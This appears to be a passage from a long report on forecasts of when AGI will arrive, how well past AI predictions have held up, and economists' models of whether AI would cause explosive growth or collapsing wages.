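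LEAP and Metaculus are much further apart, with medians of 2050 and 2030. Timing explains little of the gap, since Metaculus's median was still 2032 in March 2026, shortly before LEAP's survey. The remaining eighteen years must come from a mix of differences in how the questions define AGI, who answers them and what those people believe. Nobody has put both questions to both groups to separate these causes. The gap is large enough to matter for policy, since LEAP's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Metaculus gives general AI a 75% chance by October 2036.

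People also disagree when they answer the same question. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Agreeing on a definition would not remove either source of variation. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

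Forecasters disagree partly about what benchmark results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect rapid gains and still think AGI is decades away if they believe benchmarks measure little of what human work requires. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

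Forecasts also differ on whether current trends will last. METR's 80% time horizon was about an hour and a half when LEAP's survey began in April 2026. Reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings, which would happen in 2027 if each took four to seven months. The experts' median of 2030 implies eighteen months to two years per doubling. Both forecasts use METR's measure, so definitions cannot explain the difference. The median expert expected progress to slow sharply, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that it will continue or accelerate.

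## How well earlier forecasts have held up

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and many of those dates have passed. Early forecasters overestimated how fast AI would progress. Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated it, though they were usually predicting test scores and company revenue, not when AGI would arrive.

### Early misses

The best-known failed forecast is by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The sentence is usually dated to his book *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), though *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) dates it to 1960. No machine had come close by 1985, so the forecast failed on either date. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something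 near the robots of science fiction by the mid-1970s. A few years later, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Instead, funding fell sharply in the first "AI winter".

Simon did not expect the machines he forecast to cause mass unemployment. When the economist Robert Heilbroner warned of long-run joblessness, Simon replied in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books that automation had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing but not, on balance, out of the labour market. The machines he forecast never arrived, so his view of their effect on employment remains untested.

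Vinge's forecast is still open for four more years. The thirty years he allowed in 1993 ended in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030. Von Foerster's forecast that the population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 was wrong.

Until AGI arrives, every predicted date that passes will be wrong, however skilled the forecaster. The number of failed predictions is therefore weak evidence about the next date. How forecasters chose their dates is more informative.

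### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the stated year if someone gave a year with even odds.

The study tested a joke that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, near enough to matter but too far off to embarrass the forecaster. Of 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those showed much the same pattern. A second joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, did not hold up, since only 12 of 55 predictions put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

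The study's well-known finding that experts predict no differently from anyone else rests on a mistake. In 2016, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reported that the column used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation. The share of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers working on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but the occupations seem to differ, and the preference for a date about twenty years away still appears in most of them.

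Armstrong and Sotala also explain why a good forecasting record might be impossible. People can often predict how long steady work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major open problem. If AGI needs ideas of that kind, forecasters cannot use past trends to date it, and it could arrive earlier or later than they expect.

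### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than most forecasters. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded his own 147 predictions for 2009, made in the 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% accuracy rate that his admirers quote combines the first two groups.

He marked his predictions generously. He rated some "essentially correct" even though he thought they were still a few years from coming true, reasoning that his book made predictions by decade. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he accepted phones in shirt pockets and iPods worn on a sleeve as examples. He also counted music players and cameras as portable computers without keyboards.

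Independent markers gave Kurzweil about half the score he gave himself, or less. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated statements from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers put those figures at 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

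None of these percentages is exact. Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements, and the division affects the score. One volunteer rejected a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but marked as true the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Kurzweil therefore gets one miss and one hit, although the hit took no foresight. Readers of the results also pointed out that the volunteers might not have known about the newest products, which would make the scores too low. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* attributes much of the difficulty to soft definitions and vague wording.

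Volunteers later graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in the same way and judged about half of them plainly false. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought he had done fairly well on software, such as speech recognition and translation, but had expected hardware and biology to change much more than they did. Errors of that kind cast doubt on his forecast of a singularity in 2045, which now depends on robots that connect the brain to AI. They cast less doubt on his forecast of human-level AI in 2029.

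### The recent record

More recent forecasts have instead tended to be too late. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), used a small group of judges to check the task forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys. The 2016 survey did well, with median dates that were too early for six tasks and too late for six. By the time Alexander checked the 2022 survey, AI had achieved nine of its tasks, all sooner than the median forecast. Some respondents were predicting things that had already happened. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, achieved five of the nine, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

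In October 2026 Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
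| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

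Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. He explains his own errors by saying that progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

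Ajeya Cotra's forecast looked wrong sooner than any of these. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that figure in case the faster recent pace continued. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the next ten months would reach her forecast. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she was guessing more than 100 hours for the end of the year. METR's estimate was very uncertain, but she also noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, though only four of them reliably. This was Cotra's assessment of her own forecast, made ten months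 before the year ended, and METR may not have long enough tasks to test it.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusual in containing enough dated numbers to grade as a whole. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, grade it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each number, they compare the actual pace of progress with the scenario's, with 100% meaning on schedule. They put the overall pace in February at about 65%.

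That figure averages very different results. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Counting every prediction equally, instead of averaging within categories first, would have given an overall figure of 75%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think that is a worse measure.

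In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in which predictions it graded, because the group had dropped some older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench forecast had done badly. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group concedes had not happened. In November, Lifland and colleagues claimed that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario, but that claim covers only one of the scenario's measures.

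In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right, and that two of the exceptions, American limits on chip exports and AI beating people at the game Diplomacy, happened sooner than he expected. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his assessment is not independent.

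### Why test scores do not confirm an economic date

Forecasts about work have done worse than forecasts about tests. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger tracks twelve prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and by August it had settled five. The one that came true was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than average. It also counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, whereas Todd allows company leaders up to an extra year. Todd's rule is reasonable for judging whether someone understands the technology, but for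 a government working to a deadline, a year's error could decide whether a reform is ready.

A good forecast of a test score supports only the first premise of the argument for a deadline, that the milestone will arrive around a certain date. To predict an economic date, a forecaster must also know whether the test resembles paid work, how quickly employers will adopt the system, and how adoption will affect output and wages. An error at any of these steps can move the date by years. The gap between tests and paid work appears even in programming, where AI is strongest. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an October report by Ars Technica on a study in which coding agents led to more code but not more finished software.

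Revenue is better evidence than a test score, because customers pay for what they find useful. But $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world economy, and AI companies' revenue does not show how much their customers gain or which workers those customers stop employing.

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of economic transformation, because the predicted dates have not arrived. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but someone who expects a transformation in 2030 could have made that short-term forecast as easily as someone who expects one in 2100.

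AI solved a problem that researchers had expected to take until about 2054, and national economic statistics barely changed. Either great ability takes a long time to affect an economy, or most work needs abilities other than mathematics. Under both explanations, a date for AGI is a poor guide to when wages would change.

### Whether the date always recedes

Critics often say that the singularity always stays the same distance away. The AI version, which Alexander calls Platt's Law, is that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years ahead. It is named after Charles Platt, the writer who had teased Vinge about thirty years of such claims. If the law held, the forecast date would move one year later every year. For the 32 tasks in the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half as fast as the law requires.

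The researchers' forecast for machines that outperform people at every task fell from 45 years away in the 2016 survey to 24 in the 2023 one. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 has not changed since 1999. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo's median then moved about two years closer between January and August 2026.

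The charge is therefore false as a description of recent forecasts, though some forecasters may still have the habit that prompted it. The AI researchers' latest survey gives 24 years, which falls within Armstrong and Sotala's popular range of 16 to 25, as does LEAP's conditional median of 2050. People usually treat these forecasts as cautious, and respondents may have chosen them partly because two or three decades sounds sensible. Metaculus's four years and Kokotajlo's one or two are much too short to fit the pattern.

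A shift toward earlier dates does not confirm that the forecasts are right. Forecasters read one another and react to the same results, so their medians can move together and all be wrong. A date that has moved by two years in seven months could also move back.

The shortest forecasts have the advantage that people can check them soon. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a test of that prediction. It fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI is obviously incapable of several kinds of automation. The easiest of these to judge is automating all or nearly all of AI research and development. Redwood expected the prediction to fail. The test concerns what AI *could* automate if companies and regulators let it, so the prediction could pass without any change in employment.

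## Whether economic output would accelerate as fast as AI

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as before, but economic growth has not accelerated comparably. The argument for a deadline assumes that it soon will. Economists have worked out fairly exactly the conditions under which capable AI would make growth explode. Much of their disagreement is about the last few kinds of work, which machines might do late or never.

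### Workers that can be built

A limited supply of workers normally reduces the returns to investment. A firm that doubles its machines without doubling its staff gets less than twice the output. AI and robots that could replace workers in every task would remove this limit, because firms could build more of them instead of hiring people. More output would then pay for more machines, which would produce more output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe this as the case in which machines can self-replicate.

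The speed of this loop depends on how much each unit of capital produces. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and owns capital worth 2.5 years of output, the values that Jones and Tonetti, discussed below, use for the United States. Investment adds 8% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 3%. If capital does all the work, output also grows by 3%, which is not explosive. If better technology doubled the output of each unit of capital, growth would be 11%, and if it quadrupled that output, growth would be 27%. Replacing workers therefore makes very fast growth possible, but only if technology also improves a great deal.

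Most models of explosive growth assume that AI automates research as well as other work. In an economy that can build both workers and researchers, each round of investment adds workers and also produces new ideas that everyone can use.

### The conditions for an explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) sets out conditions for accelerating growth that many later models build on. If machines do every task in producing goods, and technology keeps improving, growth accelerates forever but always stays finite. If machines do all the research, output can reach infinity on a definite date, provided that existing ideas make new ones easier to find.

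An explosion may not even require full automation. Let G be the share of production tasks that machines do and R the share of research tasks. Let e be the effect of technology on output, and p the effect of existing ideas on the discovery of new ones. In one version of the model, growth explodes if

eR / [(1 − G)(1 − p)] > 1.

If e is 1 and p is ½, machines need to do just over a third of the tasks in both production and research. But p may be negative, since researchers usually find the easy ideas first. Cunningham and colleagues note that discoveries have become harder to make in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If p is −2, a value Jones and Tonetti take from earlier research, the threshold rises to three-quarters. Charles Jones has since noted an error in the published proof of this result, and the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof.

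The formula also assumes that doing more of one task can make up fairly well for doing less of another. If it cannot, machines have to do every task before growth explodes. Aghion and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by dividing work into cognitive and physical tasks. An infinitely intelligent machine would raise output only modestly if production still depended on physical work that it could not improve. For output to explode, the machine would also have to find much better ways to do physical work.

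They doubt that intelligence alone would be enough to make economic output accelerate as fast as AI. The speed of computation has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. Useful ideas may also run out, in which case greater intelligence would not help find more.

### From AI research to the whole economy

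In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one field helps the others. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would make software research cheaper. In a second loop, higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

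Davidson and colleagues ran what they call a simple simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The model economy reaches a singularity within six years. This is the most direct support for a short gap between an AI milestone and an economic transformation, but the six years start when AI fully automates software research, so the result gives no calendar date. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, which leaves open how fast it would spread.

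Models of this kind usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand researchers or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces and do them at the same time. It still forecasts an explosion from automated research, though probably later than the standard models imply. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Cancer research and software design could therefore speed up by very different amounts.

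### A worked example of bottlenecks

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, and its output is the harmonic mean of productivity in each. Average speed over equal distances is also a harmonic mean. If a driver covers half a journey at 50 km/h and the other half instantly, the average speed is 100 km/h, and only speeding up the slow half can raise it.

If xᵢ is productivity in task i, output is

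Y = 1 / (average of 1/xᵢ).

Every xᵢ starts at 1, so output starts at 1. When AI makes a task free, xᵢ becomes infinite and 1/xᵢ falls to zero. If AI makes a share s of tasks free, output rises to 1/(1 − s). Making half the tasks free therefore at most doubles output, and making 90% free at most multiplies it by ten. Making half the tasks ten times as productive already multiplies output by 1.8, so a further millionfold improvement in the same tasks adds little.

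Doubling output over ten years takes about 7% growth a year, on top of the growth the economy would have had anyway. A tenfold rise takes about 26% a year. Growth of 30% a year for a decade would multiply output almost fourteenfold, which would require AI to make 93% of tasks free. Whatever share of tasks AI makes free, the extra growth ends after ten years unless AI then takes on more tasks.

The example understates the gain because it holds the labour and capital in each task fixed. If the workers from the half of tasks that AI does for free moved to the other half and were equally good at it, they could double output there. Total output would then be four times its original level, or about 15% growth a year over the decade. New investment and research on the remaining tasks would add more. But the cost of chips and electricity would reduce the gain, and the time firms take to adopt AI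 would delay it.

The harmonic mean also builds in an assumption about how well cheap tasks can make up for scarce ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, making a single task free is enough for infinite output. The harmonic mean has σ = ½. More generally, making a share s of the economy free multiplies output by

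[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 (harmonic mean) | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

When AI can do only a little of the economy's work, the value of σ hardly matters. When AI can do 90% of it, σ determines whether the result is a moderate boom or a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Economists have estimated σ from past changes, in which no large part of the economy became free, so their estimates may not hold for changes this extreme.

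### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

The general formula comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the most detailed case for slow acceleration. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2% of US output, so making all of it free would raise output by only about 1%. They roughly assume that cognitive work a person could do remotely on a computer is worth a third of output, so making all of that free would raise output by about 19%.

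This second figure is surprisingly low partly because the calculation keeps every worker in the same job. If all the displaced cognitive workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%.

Jones and Tonetti also measured how much past growth came from automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. This evidence supports both sides, because it explains why excelling at a few tasks adds little but also implies that growth would jump if AI let firms automate many new tasks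 at once.

The historical figures are uncertain because no official statistics show when firms automated each task. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

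They then simulated two futures, with AI automating both production and research.

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Annual growth per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth.
- **All machines improve as fast as computers have.** Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

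Jones and Tonetti regard these as two extremes, but people who expect AGI soon would not accept the second as an upper limit, because even there automation takes about forty years to reach the last tasks. If AI and robots could do all work by 2035, Jones and Tonetti's own equations would give explosive growth much earlier. For this reason, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 in a July 2026 reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

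Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated house and running a kindergarten class. Robots might learn to do the wiring, but the other two are harder to judge because families may want a person even if a machine is competent. If 5% of tasks stayed human forever, making the other 95% free would raise output about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

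The strongest historical support for weak links is that computing has become almost free without speeding up growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone must still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet arrived. This is good evidence against assuming that any impressive technology will raise the growth rate, but weaker evidence about AI that could also decide which matrix to invert.

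### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus searched US data for signs of an approaching growth explosion. He defined the singularity as the point when annual growth passes 20%. In his model, growth keeps accelerating if information can easily replace ordinary inputs such as labour, energy and materials (an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1). Otherwise, better computers eventually stop affecting growth.

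He derived seven tests from this idea. The results are for the United States.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast productivity growth | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No; slightly slower after 1990 than before |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes; up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
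| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate, relative to wages | No; the decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No; it grew slightly more slowly |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Yes; software, research and other intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012 |
| Wages grow faster | No; growth fell from 2% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

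Nordhaus estimated how long the trends behind the two positive results would take to reach a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information in capital would take more than a century to reach the level needed for a singularity.

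Nordhaus (2021) published a later version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, and a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports the same conclusion, that a singularity is unlikely before 2100. Jones and Tonetti's data, which allow a rough update of the capital test, put capital's share of business income at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, a rise of about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate the share would reach 80% around 2120, so the trend has not sped up since Nordhaus measured it, although the two datasets cover slightly different parts of the economy.

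The tests show that no explosion was under way. They are much less useful for estimating when one might begin, because Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line, while the theory he was testing predicts that they will steepen. In one of his simulations, growth keeps accelerating and passes 200% a year after about seventy years. His data also end by 2014, before companies had AI that could write software or do research.

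### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin raised a similar question in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that people who worked with computers saw rapid progress everywhere because they spent their lives in the one sector that had it. Anyone could download shelves of books in minutes by then, but Quiggin's copy had taken six weeks to arrive by post from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. The average American was also spending more time in the car than a generation earlier.

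*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) reissued the review on 29 November with a new introduction. Quiggin argues that the effect of cheaper computing depends on whether demand for it grows faster than its price falls. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on computing, and its share of the economy grows. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter. For decades, falling prices and rising demand have roughly cancelled out, and information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

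Small differences in how buyers respond to price matter because the price of computing falls so far. If each 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by 1.1%, spending on computing will have doubled by the time it is a thousand times cheaper. If the quantity rises by only 0.9%, spending will have halved. Quiggin says nobody can tell for sure, but he thinks the evidence slightly favours a future in which AI transforms coding and mathematics while leaving many other activities largely untouched. Society would still gain a great deal, but investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres.

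The main reply is that AI able to do most work would not be one sector among many. Past computers needed a person to use them, so the number of available users soon limited the demand for cheaper computing. AI that could do the person's job would have a far larger market, since around two-thirds of US output pays for labour. Computing's steady share over past decades therefore does not show how demand would respond to such AI. Quiggin accepts the point in part, writing that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents became real. His argument is best read as a warning about less capable AI, however impressive it is at particular jobs.

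### The range of forecasts

Published forecasts range from almost no effect on economic growth to explosive growth within years. Jones and Tonetti cite the first two estimates in the table, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Those two are for productivity growth, and the rest are for growth in output or income.

| Forecast | Made | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year over a decade |
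| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 0.7 points of extra growth a year over a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | March 2026 | About 2.5% annual growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | March 2026 | Nearly 10% annual growth by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | July 2026 | At least 30% annual growth by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 2026 | Singularity within six years, if AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere |

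By Acemoglu's figure, the economy would be less than 1% larger after ten years than otherwise, and by Aghion and Bunel's, about 7% larger. At 30% growth a year, output would double every two years and eight months.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that the range is so wide because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. The low estimates assume recent models such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume systems that do not yet exist. This explains much of the gap between Acemoglu and Davidson, who are forecasting the effects of different technologies, but not all of it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress.

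*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. This middle position still seems right. The paper's open questions include how strictly governments would regulate AI and how far physical bottlenecks would slow production, neither of which depends on how clever the AI is.

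### What growth figures can show

A boom in data centres can raise measured output even if the AI inside them never makes anyone more productive, because construction itself counts as output. Output per hour worked is a better test of whether AI is replacing labour or making it more effective.

The absence of a jump in growth so far is only weak evidence about the next decade. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that earlier technologies showed up in economic data years or decades after they arrived, once businesses had reorganised around them. Growth figures could still rule out some paths fairly soon. If all machines were improving as fast as computers have, growth per person would pass 6% by about 2030, which would be obvious in the data. On Jones and Tonetti's slower path, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether it eventually explodes or stagnates permanently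 at the pace of the last tasks done by humans.

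## Whether jobs and wages would collapse

The case for reforming taxes and welfare by a certain date depends more on pay than on output. Most households live on their pay, and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing it. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that if machines did most of the work, wages would no longer be a reliable way to distribute what the economy produces.

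An economy can grow while total pay falls. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while workers' share of it drops from 55% to 20%. Total pay falls from 55 to 40, and a government that taxes pay at 30% collects 12 instead of 16.5. If workers' share fell only to 45%, total pay would rise to 90. So even if a forecast of explosive growth is correct, households may or may not need a new source of income.

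### How automation raises pay and then lowers it

When machines take over some tasks, firms produce more, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable because they now limit output. But the workers who did the automated tasks have to move into the remaining ones, and the more workers those tasks already have, the less an extra worker adds. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out when the second effect outweighs the first. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines move up the ranking as computing improves.

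A small version of their model has four machines for every worker, and a machine does any task it can do exactly as well as a person. Output is again a harmonic mean across tasks. If machines can do a share s of the tasks and there are K machines per worker, then

output per worker Y = 1 / [s²/K + (1 − s)²], and pay = (1 − s)²Y².

Pay here is the extra output that one more worker would add.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Pay | Workers' share of output |
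|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Pay peaks when machines can do about 55% of tasks. By 80%, pay has fallen more than 60% from its peak, although a fifth of tasks still need a person. At that point people are no longer scarcer than machines, so an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine.

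Building more machines would raise pay again. With eight machines per worker and 80% of tasks automated, pay would be 2.8, because the tasks left to people would again be short of workers. But once machines can do every task, pay stays at 1 no matter how many machines firms build.

### The cost of the machine as a cap

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a machine that does the same work costs $12 an hour to run. The bookkeeper can keep earning $30 only by moving to work that machines can't do. Once machines can do everything, there is no such work, and no employer will pay more than $12 for an hour of bookkeeping. If the machine's cost falls to $6 an hour, the most an employer will pay also falls to $6.

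The cap on pay need not fall to zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that a person who keeps the books frees a computer for other work. In his model, pay settles at the value of the computing that a worker saves. If an hour of bookkeeping takes six units of computing and each unit is worth $2, the bookkeeper earns $12 an hour. Computing keeps expanding while the number of workers doesn't, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers. Some work, such as hospitality or live performance, may stay with people indefinitely, but firms would have a reason to automate it if its pay rose past the cap.

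*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) reaches the harsher result that pay falls to zero, because it removes human labour from the equation for output once machines can replace it. That assumes the conclusion, since someone who can do work that would cost $12 by computer is still worth $12 to an employer. But a positive wage may be too low to live on.

Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay after AGI is at least as high as before it. If it were lower, a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce as they did before and earn their old wages. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo's is an economy with no computing, which corresponds to the top row of the table, where pay is 1, the same as in the bottom row. Workers today already benefit from machines that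 do part of the work, so their pay could fall a great deal without contradicting Restrepo's theorem. The proof fails if workers and machines compete for another scarce resource, such as land, because the zone without AGI would have to outbid the AGI economy for it.

### Four paths for pay

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, all starting with workers receiving 66% of output.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Pay |
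|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rises with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
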